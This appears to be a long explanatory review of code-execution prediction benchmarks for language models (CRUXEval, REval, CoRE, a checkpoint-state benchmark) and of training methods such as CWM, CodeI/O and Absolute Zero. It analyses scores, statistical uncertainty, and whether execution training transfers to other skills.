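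DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost about one point or less on the same LiveCodeBench test, but wrote two to three times as much. On four of the 479 questions, QwQ-32B got stuck in a loop and wrote more than 32,000 tokens. In one of these cases, it had already worked out and checked the correct answer, −1. It then brought up a comment giving the return value as 12, expressed doubt about its answer, and eventually wrote "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

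These results are from models released up to 2025, and the strongest models of December 2026 may well ignore false comments more reliably. Short mutated programs are unlikely to reveal much about these newer models, since o3-mini already scored almost 100% on such programs. To test whether a current model still falls back on familiar patterns, an evaluator would need mutants of longer programs, where DeepSeek Coder did so most.

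## Testing longer runs and the values inside them

CRUXEval can no longer rank strong models, though it still separates weak ones. GPT-4 led the original tests with an output score of 81.9%. By late 2025, laboratories training open models were reporting scores above 90%. The table combines the result from *CWM* (September 2025) with scores from three other reports. *LLaDA2.0* (December 2025) covers models that fill in many words at a time. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (March 2026) compares code models. *Think Twice* (October 2026) covers small base models, which have had no instruction tuning.

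| Model | Reported | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM 32B, with reasoning | September 2025 | – | 94.3 |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 40B Thinking | March 2026 | 87.4 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | March 2026 | 87.1 | 90.4 |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 40B Instruct | March 2026 | 93.5 | 87.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | March 2026 | 92.2 | 86.2 |
| LLaDA2.0-flash | December 2025 | – | 85.1 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | March 2026 | 15.2 | 46.9 |
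| Qwen3.5 9B, base | October 2026 | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Metis-1.6 Logos, base | October 2026 | 23.7 | 23.4 |

These are all open models. The closed models that led the field in December 2026 would probably do at least as well as the best of them.

The two highest output scores are 0.3 points apart, or two or three items, but Wang's rule of thumb requires a gap of 1.6 points to distinguish two scores at this level. The same rule allows only about five distinguishable steps between 94.3% and 100%. Some of the last few dozen items may also be unsuitable, like the ones that require counting to around 30, so a model that misses them isn't necessarily worse at following code.

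Differences in how laboratories run the test can matter far more. Qwen3 235B Thinking's scores of 15.2% and 46.9% can hardly reflect its ability, because the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scores about 66% on both tasks in the same report. The larger model probably wrote answers that the grader couldn't parse. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) also found signs that output format explains much of the gap between two half-billion-parameter models. Readers should also check the column labels, because *Seed-Coder* (2025) swaps the definitions of the two tasks, as Hui and colleagues did.

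Developers often stop reporting scores on a test once it becomes too easy. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for example, launched without scores for MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which several models had already scored above 90%. But as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out, a missing score doesn't prove that a test is too easy, because the developer may have omitted it to save money or to make the model look better.

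### Four questions about one program

One way to make output prediction harder is to make the program run longer. Suppose a model carries out each pass through a loop correctly 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes are independent and never cancel out. It would get through 5 passes without a mistake 99.5% of the time, but through 1,002 passes only 37% of the time.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from October 2026, compares shorter and longer runs in 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each case has a short input and a long input, named for the number of steps the program takes on them. The model has to predict:

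- the final output for the short input
- the final output for the long input
- the values of certain variables at a set point inside a loop, on the long input
- the values of the same variables just after that loop ends, on the long input

Most of the programs solve hard contest problems. LiveCodeBench supplied 283 in Python and 35 in C++, and another collection, CodeContests, supplied 22 in C++. Intent Computing's team added 30 textbook algorithms and one routine from the NetworkX library, which accounts for the last 30 cases.

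The team ran every program to check the questions before giving them to any model. The long input had to take more steps than the short one in three separate measurements, and at least one of the chosen variables had to change between the two checkpoints. The code the team added to print the variables had to leave the program's normal output unchanged. A later audit still found errors in the checkpoints of seven CodeContests cases, so the team corrected them and collected the 69 affected answers again.

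The case abc310_e shows how the four questions work. Its program reads a text made up of 0s and 1s. With the variables renamed, the main part is:

```python
zeros = ones = 0
total = 0
for c in text:
    if c == "0":
        new_zeros = 1
        new_ones = zeros + ones
    else:
        new_zeros = ones
        new_ones = zeros + 1
    total += new_ones
    zeros, ones = new_zeros, new_ones
print(total)
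```

The program reduces every stretch of the text to a single 0 or 1 by combining the stretch's characters from left to right with NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. `zeros` and `ones` count the stretches ending at the current character that reduce to 0 and to 1, and `total` counts all the stretches so far that reduce to 1.

The short input is "00110", which takes five passes:

| Character | `zeros` | `ones` | `total` |
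|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

So the program prints 9. The long input is "01" written 501 times. It takes 1,002 passes, and the program prints 251502.

For the question inside the loop, the program stops at the start of pass 502, after 501 complete passes. At that point `total` is 63,250, and `ones` and `new_ones` are both 500. After the loop, `total` is 251,502 and the other two are both 2. (They always match at these points because the last line of the loop copies one into the other.)

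A solver can find the total without working through all 1,002 passes. The first "01" adds 2 to `total`, the second adds 4, the third adds 6, and so on. After k pairs the total is k(k + 1), so 501 pairs give 501 × 502 = 251,502.

The question about values inside the loop needs a little more care, because the program has processed 250 pairs and one extra 0. The pairs give 250 × 251 = 62,750, and the extra 0 adds 500, for a total of 63,250. A solver who understood the loop perfectly but thought that the program stopped at the end of pass 502 would wrongly answer 63,252, 2 and 2.

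### How far accuracy fell

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each model and reasoning setting, excluding the few requests that produced no reply. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" means the lowest setting its provider offers.

| Model and setting | Short input | Long input | Inside the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
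| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gap between the best and worst models is much wider on the harder questions. At high reasoning, it is 11 points on short inputs, 33 on long inputs and 49 on questions about the values inside the loop.

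The two output questions use the same program, so the team also counted how often a model got only one of them right. Across 2,397 pairs of answers about Python programs, the model was right only on the short input 528 times and only on the long one 147 times.

High-reasoning settings account for 339 of the 528 but only 26 of the 147, so most of the reversals came from models with reasoning off. Some long inputs may have outputs that are easier to guess.

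The average drop across these pairs was 15.9 points (95% interval 12.1 to 20.1). For the high-reasoning settings alone, it was 22.8 points (interval 18.0 to 27.9). Scores with reasoning off had less room to fall because those models got most of the short questions wrong.

The NetworkX routine was too hard for almost every model. It uses the network simplex method, which finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, all of them about final outputs. The other six settings answered none correctly.

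These scores are too low to rank the models, and one routine can't represent library code in general. But including it lowers the averages. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol would score 80.4% overall instead of 74.8%, with 70.8% inside the loop and 68.6% after it.

### What else changes with the input

GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 93.0% to 77.0% doesn't show that the length of the run caused the extra errors. The researchers warn that a longer input can also change which branches the program takes, the values it calculates and the length of the answer. For example, the loop in abc310_e alternates strictly between its two branches on the long input but not on the short one. The numbers are also much larger, and the answer has six digits instead of one.

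The questions about variables change even more things at once. The prompt includes extra code, and the model has to work out when that code runs and give several values in a structured format. One wrong value makes the whole answer wrong, so a model that got each of three independent values right 90% of the time would get all three right only 73% of the time.

In abc310_e, the values after the loop include `total`, which is also the final output. A model could therefore score lower on the values than on the output even if it followed the run equally well both times.

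Questions inside the loop cover a shorter run than those after it, so they should be easier if mistakes build up steadily with every pass. DeepSeek-V4-Pro at high reasoning scored 13 points higher inside the loop than after it. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 2 points higher at high reasoning, which could easily be chance, and about 5 points lower with reasoning off.

The researchers also tested whether run length and state size affected errors within each type of question, using 8,721 answers about Python programs. Their regression controlled for question type, the collection each program came from and the model setting. Doubling the number of steps raised the odds of an error by about 5% (95% interval −1% to +11%), and doubling the peak size of the program state raised them by about 2%. Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

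They then added a measure that they call cumulative state load, which combines the length of the run with the amount of data at each step:

L = |S₁| + |S₂| + … + |S_T|

Here |S_t| is the size of the program state at step t, and T is the number of steps. This measure didn't help explain the errors. Adding it to the regression raised the estimated effect of doubling the number of steps from 5% to about 20%. The three measures are so closely correlated that the regression can't reliably separate their effects.

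Shortcuts like k(k + 1) could explain a weak effect of length if models often found them, but a small experiment suggests that knowing a shortcut isn't enough. The researchers chose 12 hard programs with long runs and gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct rule about how each one behaves, but not the answer. It got 26 of 36 answers right with the rule and 24 without it. When it also had to show its reasoning, it got 24 right with or without the rule. In some answers, it stated the rule correctly but then made a mistake in the arithmetic or in copying the values.

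To measure the effect of length alone, a tester would have to hold the other factors fixed. For example, repeating "01" 5, 50 and 500 times in abc310_e keeps the same alternation between branches. Changing the program to keep only the last digit of each variable after every pass would also stop the numbers and the answer from growing. The model could still look for a repeating pattern.

### Asking about single lines

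In LiveCodeBench's execution task, models predict only final outputs, but the programs are more complex than CRUXEval's. Their average cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of independent paths through a program, is 4.1, compared with 2.4 for CRUXEval. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) describes a collection that keeps adding problems to limit contamination. Even so, the execution task is now too easy for strong models. In Lam and colleagues' tests, o3-mini with high reasoning effort answered every question about the unmodified programs correctly.

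REval, the benchmark from *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, tests models on single lines of a program as well as its output. It has 3,152 problems based on HumanEval and on ClassEval, a collection of handwritten Python classes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in 2024.

| Question | GPT-4 Turbo | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Does this line run? | 88.4 | 61.0 |
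| What are this variable's value and type after this line? | 71.4 | 35.6 |
| Which line runs next? | 57.7 | 19.4 |
| What is the output? | 82.6 | 61.8 |

The first question has only two possible answers, so the average of 61.0% is not far above guessing.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 25 points higher on REval's output question than on its question about which line runs next. REval is built on the assumption that each question requires the knowledge needed for the one before it. If that were strictly true, the output question should be the hardest.

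One of their examples helps explain why the questions don't form a neat sequence. The end of a function that finds the largest prime factor of `n` is:

```python
for j in range(2, n + 1):
    if n % j == 0 and is_prime(j):
        largest = max(largest, j)
return largest
```

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and Code Llama 34B which line runs after `largest = max(largest, j)` when `n` is 15. Both models chose the `return` line, but the correct answer is the `for` line. The researchers explain that `j` can only be 3 or 5 at that point, so the loop still has numbers to go through.

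Python goes back to the `for` line after every pass, including the last, to check whether any items are left. The answer is therefore the same for every input, and a model can get it right by knowing how loops work, without following this run.

REval's consistency score gives a model 1 point if all four answers are right, 1/2 if only the last is wrong, 1/4 if only the first two are right, 1/8 if only the first is right and 0 for every other pattern. The points are averaged and put on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.5, and the average for all the models was 10.3. If GPT-4 Turbo's four results had been unrelated, it would have got all four right about 30% of the time and scored about 35 with partial points included, so its successes overlapped somewhat more than chance would predict.

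REval's consistency score mostly reflects accuracy. A model that gets all four answers wrong is consistent by REval's own definition of the sequence but scores 0. Across the 15 models, the consistency score correlates at 0.94 with average accuracy.

A tester can also ask for the whole trace. The model in *CWM*, which was trained on real traces, wrote out CRUXEval runs line by line. It got 96.9% of the program states exactly right and about 88% of the final outputs. With ordinary written reasoning, it got 94.3% of the outputs right but used more than twice as many tokens. A full trace shows where the first mistake occurred, which a few selected questions may not, but it quickly becomes impractical as runs get longer.

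### Different programs with the same behaviour

*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could follow several programs that solve the same problem. It used 255 correct solutions, written by seven models, to 60 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. Five models then used real execution traces to write 243 questions about intermediate steps, and human experts checked the questions.

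The score for each problem is

score = I × W

I is 1 if the model predicts every output of every solution correctly and 0 otherwise. W is the share of questions about intermediate steps that the model answers correctly.

When GPT-5 answered without a chain of thought, its average I was 84.6% but its average W was only 19.0%. Gao, Peng and colleagues call this "superficial execution" and conclude that models reach correct outputs through shortcuts instead of following the run.

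A problem with the prompt or the answer format would explain GPT-5's low W score more easily than an inability to follow its own correct answers. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its W from 19.0% to 64.9%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 68.0% on W without such a prompt, although it was much worse than GPT-5 at predicting outputs.

With a chain of thought, seven of the eight models scored between 63.0% and 67.6% on the questions about intermediate steps, a surprisingly narrow range for models of such different strength. This may be because about a third of the questions are ambiguous or have answers that the grader rarely accepts.

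An example the researchers gave to the question-writing models shows how this could happen. The program keeps a running total of the numbers in a table and skips the rest of a row when it reaches −1. The question gives the row as 10, −1, 5 and asks for the total just after the program leaves it. The listed answer is 16, because an earlier row had brought the total to 6. Someone who thought this row was the whole input would reasonably answer 10.

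A wrong answer about an intermediate value doesn't prove that a correct output was a lucky guess, even when the question is clear. A model could use k(k + 1) as a sound way to find the output of abc310_e without ever working out the value of `ones` in the middle of the loop. The model answers the two questions separately and may use a different method for each. Questions about intermediate values are most useful for finding errors that don't show in the output, for example when a function can return only True or False.

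I is also a strict measure, because one wrong prediction among about 33 per problem reduces it to 0. GPT-5 scored 84.6% on I but averaged 95.4% when the researchers gave partial credit across solutions. Random errors would produce a gap like this even if code style made no difference.

The comparison by author provides better evidence that style matters, because models usually did best on code from their own family. OpenAI's models, for example, scored 98.2% on solutions written by OpenAI models. It is unclear how many problems the main results cover, because the paper describes 60 problems but the published values of I are all multiples of 1/91.

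### Finding inputs for long runs

The checkpoint benchmark, REval, CoRE and LiveCodeBench's execution task all give the model an input, and none requires it to find an input that produces a given result. Answers to input-finding questions are easy to grade by running the program, but it is harder to ensure the questions test whether a model can handle a long run.

Suppose a model has to find a text that makes the program in abc310_e print 251502. The text must have at least 709 characters, because a text of n characters has n(n + 1)/2 stretches of consecutive characters and `total` counts each of them at most once. A model could know what to write and still fail because it left out one character.

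With a smaller target such as 9, a short text is enough, so the question no longer requires a long run. In many other programs, the solver could choose an input that ends the loop early. The tester could require a minimum number of passes through the loop and have the grader count them, but a solver using trial and error would then have to simulate a long run for every input it tries.

A program that transforms a single number over 1,000 passes would keep the answer short. But if each pass is easy to undo, the solver may find a simple formula for the whole run. If the passes scramble the number as a hash function does, hardly any solver could find the input. The tester would need programs between these extremes, and their difficulty might depend more on how hard each pass is to undo than on the number of passes.

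*CWM* includes a small, related test of finding inputs, HaltEval-prelim. It has 230 Python programs, half of which always finish. For each program, the model must either say that it always finishes or give an input that makes it run forever. The grader runs the program on that input and accepts the answer if the program is one that can run forever and is still running after five seconds.

With reasoning, CWM and Qwen3-32B both scored about 94% at predicting whether a program finishes, while answering "finishes" every time would score 50%. Meta's researchers had expected the task to be difficult. They caution that the programs are small and self-contained. A model may also need to follow only a few passes through a loop to see that it will never end.

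The path-following task in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* comes closer to a backward test of long runs, and models did poorly on its longest paths. But longer paths can also have more complicated conditions, so those scores don't isolate the effect of length either.

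## What the scores predict about other coding skills, and what training changes

Most people want a language model to write, repair and translate code, not to predict its outputs. The usual reason for testing execution anyway, given by Xu and colleagues, is that all three tasks depend on understanding how code runs. If so, models that predict execution well should also be good at other coding work, and training that improves one should improve the other.

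### Better at HumanEval, no better at execution

Gu and colleagues compared models' CRUXEval scores with their published scores on HumanEval, which tests whether models can write short functions. Among base models such as StarCoder, Mistral and Code Llama, those that did better on one test tended to do better on the other. The paper calls this correlation weak in one place and reasonably strong in another. Model size and training alone could explain it, as they could the correlation between predicting outputs and finding inputs.

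Models trained on data generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not follow this pattern. WizardCoder 34B and Phind v2, both built on Code Llama, scored over 20 points higher than Code Llama 34B on HumanEval. On CRUXEval, WizardCoder scored 42.8% on inputs and 41.2% on outputs, compared with 46.5% and 41.1% for Code Llama 34B. WizardCoder's full name suggests that it started from the Python version of Code Llama, which scored 41.5% and 40.7%. If so, the additional training barely changed its CRUXEval scores. Phi-1 beat most of the larger models on HumanEval but was among the worst on CRUXEval.

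Gu and colleagues conclude that such models may have become good at HumanEval without learning other ways of reasoning about code. The scores fit that conclusion, but they also fit two different explanations. The models may have become better at writing code in general while their ability to follow it stayed the same, or they may have improved only at exercises like HumanEval's. A second, unrelated test of code writing would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, a big gain on HumanEval was poor evidence of a gain in following code.

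### Training on the test's own kind of question

Gu and colleagues also trained Code Llama 34B directly on execution. They used 138,889 functions generated the same way as CRUXEval's but without the filters, each with an assertion that gave an input and its output. In one trial they removed every function that appeared in the benchmark. Test accuracy rose significantly for both predicting outputs and finding inputs, then levelled off, while accuracy on the training examples kept rising.

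Accuracy leveled off below 70% for both predicting outputs and finding inputs, even in the trial mentioned earlier, which added 7,259 samples of the benchmark's own functions with different inputs. That is about as accurate as GPT-4 was without a chain of thought. Gu and colleagues suggest that the tasks may be too hard to learn from this simple kind of training.

Part of the ceiling may come from having to answer at once, since the training assertions contained no intermediate steps. Meta's CWM model, which trained on vastly more execution data, was right about 67% of the time when it had to give the output immediately and 94.3% of the time with reasoning. (Another table in *CWM* gives 83.4% "without any reasoning", presumably because the model could still write out some steps there.)

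The order of the assertion's two sides also affected accuracy. The test's input questions put the output first, as in `assert output == f(`. When the training examples had the form `f(input) == output`, accuracy on the test was almost 10 points lower than with matching examples. The model also had trouble memorising the training set.

An equals sign works the same in both directions, so the order shouldn't affect a model that has learned which inputs and outputs belong together. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model may not have fully learned what `==` means. They compare the result to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A".

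But reversing the assertion also changes the task the model is trained on, because a language model learns to predict each piece of text from what comes before it. From `f("xxxxaaee") == "xxxxaa"`, it can learn to produce the output after seeing the input. This line doesn't train it to find an input for a given output, because the output comes last. The reversed line does, because it puts the output first. So the loss of almost 10 points comes partly from training on one task and testing on the other.

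The mismatched training still beat no training, so some of what the model learned carried over, perhaps familiarity with Python's string methods. To measure the effect of wording alone, an experimenter would have to keep the output before the input and change only the surrounding text, for example by replacing the assertion with an English sentence.

Gains on one test also may not carry over to another test of the same skill. *SemCoder* (2024) was an early attempt to train a small model to reason about what code does. When both models answered CRUXEval without reasoning, the trained model beat its base model, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, by 46.9% to 42.2% on finding inputs and by 47.9% to 43.6% on predicting outputs. On LiveCodeBench's output questions, it scored 38.0%, below the base model's 44.5%. The cause could be the answer format rather than a loss of skill. In the same table, the instruction-tuned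 StarCoder2 15B scores 8.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.7% for its base model, but the two score about the same on CRUXEval.

### The Code World Model

Gu and colleagues wrote in *CRUXEval* that it was unknown whether training a model on execution would make it better at writing code. Meta's *CWM* (Code World Model) is the most direct test of this so far. Its premise is that ordinary training shows a model what code looks like but not what the code does when it runs.

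Meta's team first trained the model on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code. It then added a stage of another 5 trillion tokens, called mid-training, in which 30% of the data showed code in action. Much of that data consisted of Python traces. One function in the paper, with its variables renamed, is:

```python
def f(start, passes):
    total = start
    for i in range(passes):
        total += total * i
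    return total
```

In the trace for `f(1, 3)`, `total` starts at 1, stays at 1 after the first pass, becomes 2 after the second and 6 after the third. The format abbreviates values that haven't changed. Given the source code, the model learns to predict the rest of the trace, including which line runs next.

The team traced over 120 million functions. It generated some of the inputs with a language model and the rest by fuzzing, which means trying many automatically generated values. It added 70,000 traces of correct and incorrect solutions to contest problems, and traces from the test suites of over 21,000 software repositories. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote about 75 million function traces in ordinary English, and the team kept only those that ended in the correct output.

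To see what each kind of data contributed, the team trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters. These models all trained on the same first 6 trillion tokens and differed only in the last trillion. The table shows their scores as percentages. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues, which the model has to fix as an agent that can run commands. Pull requests are changes that programmers proposed on GitHub, and agent sessions are recordings of a model trying to fix bugs in real repositories.

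| Added in the last trillion tokens | Output prediction | Input prediction | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Pull requests | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Training on execution traces raised output prediction scores by 29.3 points but input prediction scores by only 5.7. The smaller gain fits the effect of order in Gu and colleagues' trials, because a trace always runs from input to output. The training did not change the ability to fix software issues.

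The change from 18.6% to 18.4% is a single issue out of 500. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the experiment could have missed a gain or loss of about three points from the traces. The traces also barely changed another measure in the same experiment, how improbable the text of a correct fix is under the model (lower is better). Pull requests lowered it from 0.64 to 0.55, and traces lowered it only to 0.54.

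The design has some gaps. No version was trained on agent sessions without traces, so the traces may have contributed to the final 22.1%. The models were also small and had not gone through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful attempts. Meta's team emphasises that the full combination did best.

A benefit would also be hard to see on SWE-bench, because an agent that can run the code doesn't have to predict what it will do, and it has plenty of other work, such as finding the right file. A benefit should be easier to see when a model has to write code without running it, but the evidence there is indirect. In tests without reasoning, the full 32-billion-parameter CWM beat Qwen3-32B by 10.9 points at predicting outputs on CRUXEval. It was 2.9 points ahead on one test of writing short functions and 4.8 points behind on another. The two models differ in many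 ways besides the traces, but there is no sign that CWM's lead in predicting execution came with a similar lead in writing code.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites the 8-billion-parameter comparison as a reason to measure execution prediction separately from agents' performance. That seems right, since the same training can change one score by 29 points without measurably changing the other.

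*CWM* also contains evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from other tasks to output prediction. The final stage of training was reinforcement learning on software issues, contest problems and mathematics, with no exercises in predicting inputs or outputs. During this stage, output prediction with written reasoning rose from 83.3% to 94.3%. Without reasoning, the score fell slightly, from 67.8% to 66.6%, and when the model wrote out a formal trace, it hardly changed, going from 87.3% to 87.7%. The sampling settings differed before and after, but this is unlikely to explain the 11-point gain. The model seems to have learned to reason more carefully in words, which also helped it follow programs.

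### Does predicting inputs and outputs teach general reasoning?

Other researchers train models on these exercises in the hope of improving their reasoning in general. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CodeI/O*, turned about 455,000 code files into 3.5 million questions, half about inputs and half about outputs. DeepSeek-V2.5 answered each question by reasoning in plain English. Li and colleagues then trained four weaker base models on those answers before ordinary instruction tuning, and compared them with versions that had only the instruction tuning.

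Across 14 tests, including mathematics, science and logic, the average score rose by 1.4 to 2.4 points. When DeepSeek-V2.5 also got a chance to revise its wrong answers, the gains were 1.9 to 2.9 points. But three of the 14 tests are themselves execution tests: the two halves of CRUXEval and a set of output questions about LeetCode problems. Separating them from the rest, for the version without revisions, gives these average gains in points:

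| Base model | All 14 tests | Three execution tests | Other 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

So the benefit beyond execution was about one point for three of the four models. It is probably real, because most of the individual scores went up, but it is small for 3.5 million extra training examples. Li and colleagues left out the code-writing part of the one collection that has it, so none of the 14 tests measures code writing, and their results don't answer Gu and colleagues' question.

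It is also unclear how much the models learned from correct execution. About half of DeepSeek-V2.5's first answers were wrong, and Li and colleagues kept them. The Qwen model averaged 56.5% when trained only on the correct answers and 56.7% when trained on a random selection of about the same size that included wrong ones. The models may have benefited more from seeing many varied attempts at careful reasoning than from learning what each program returned. They weren't just copying a stronger teacher, because training on a general collection of web questions with answers rewritten by DeepSeek-V2.5 helped less.

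Li and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on each direction alone. The table shows its CRUXEval scores, as percentages.

| Extra training | Input prediction | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| Input questions only | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Output questions only | 61.1 | 65.6 |
| Both kinds, about the same total | 62.8 | 65.9 |

Training a model to find inputs improved its output prediction almost as much as training it to predict outputs did, but training it to predict outputs did not help it find inputs. This is likely because a model looking for an input has to simulate the program to check each candidate, while a model predicting an output never has to search. The differences between the input scores are too small to be reliable, but the pattern agrees with *CWM*, where forward traces had a small effect on input prediction.

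### Models that set their own exercises

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger gains with a method that uses no outside questions or answers. A single model invents programs and inputs, an interpreter runs them, and the model then tries to solve the resulting exercises. In each exercise, it must predict the output, find an input, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

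The model earns a reward for correct answers and also for setting useful exercises. If it solves one of its own exercises in a share r of its attempts, the reward for setting it is

reward = 1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1

An exercise that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. One that it always or never solves earns 0, because the model can learn little from it.

This training raised Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's average on three code-writing tests from 56.6% to 61.6%, and its average on six mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%. Most of the coding gain came from LiveCodeBench's code-writing task, where the score rose by 11.8 points. Scores on the other two coding tests rose by 3.0 and 0.3 points.

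We can't attribute all of these gains to input and output prediction, because a third of the exercises involved writing programs. That makes the improvement in code writing especially hard to interpret.

The gain of 15.2 points in mathematics is more surprising, since the training included no mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues compare it with an average gain of 0.65 points for models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on code writing. Most of those started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 37.0%, so they had less room to improve. A fairer comparison is with the two that started from the same coding model Zhao and colleagues used. Those gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than 15.2.

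Even so, some of the improvement may come from learning to use abilities the base model already had. This training raised the general version of Qwen2.5 7B from 27.5% to 38.4% in mathematics, but its developers' ordinary instruction tuning had brought the same base model to 37.0%. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.4 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the starting model.

During training, answers to input questions grew longer much faster than answers to the other kinds, because the model learned to try candidates until one produced the required output. Learning to propose and check candidates may help in mathematics more than any knowledge of Python does, but this can't be determined from scores alone.

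Later work has tried to reward the steps as well as the answer. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) bases its training examples on real execution traces, and shows a CodeI/O example whose reasoning goes wrong at the first formula. The ExecVerify method adds rewards for correctly predicting the next statement or a variable's value. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that ExecVerify scores these predictions independently, so a model can get credit for a later step that doesn't follow from its earlier ones.

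The same paper criticises an earlier approach, apparently *CodeReasoner*, for building its training data around Python's built-in methods. CRUXEval is also built around these methods, so a model trained on such data practises on almost exactly the kind of function the test contains. Its high score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles longer or less familiar programs.

### Looking for the program state inside the model

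A score measures only a model's answers, so it doesn't show directly whether training has taught the model to keep track of program state internally. To look for evidence of this, researchers run the model on many programs and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads or writes each token. They then train a much simpler model, called a probe, to predict a fact about the program state from those numbers, such as the current value of a variable. If the probe succeeds on new programs, the activations contain information about the state.

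In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), Jin and Rinard trained a language model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program followed a few examples of the grid at the start and end of its run, but the text never showed the grid in between. Although they trained the model only to predict the next token, a probe could recover the intermediate states from its activations, and did so more accurately as the model's training went on.

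A probe might succeed even if the model doesn't represent the program's states, because the activations also contain the program's text and the probe could compute the states from that. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands meant, for example by making the "turn left" command turn the robot right, and training new probes to recover the states under the altered rules. If the activations held only the text, the new probes should have done about as well as the original one. They did worse, which suggests that the model represented the states under the original rules.

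This still doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a value can be present in the activations without affecting the answer. Testing for that would require altering the activations to encode a different value and checking whether the answer changes to match. Jin and Rinard's language is also tiny compared with Python, and a model trained only on such programs may work quite differently from a general one.

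Probes would be most useful where a pass rate is ambiguous. A model can find the final total in the NAND program from the previous section either by simulating every pass or by using a formula. If a probe could read the loop's changing values from the activations, that would suggest simulation. A failed probe would prove little, because the model might store the values in a form the probe can't read. For wrong answers, a probe could help show whether the model lost track of the state or had the right value and wrote down another. These tests require access to a model's activations, which most outside researchers don't have for the closed models that lead the field.
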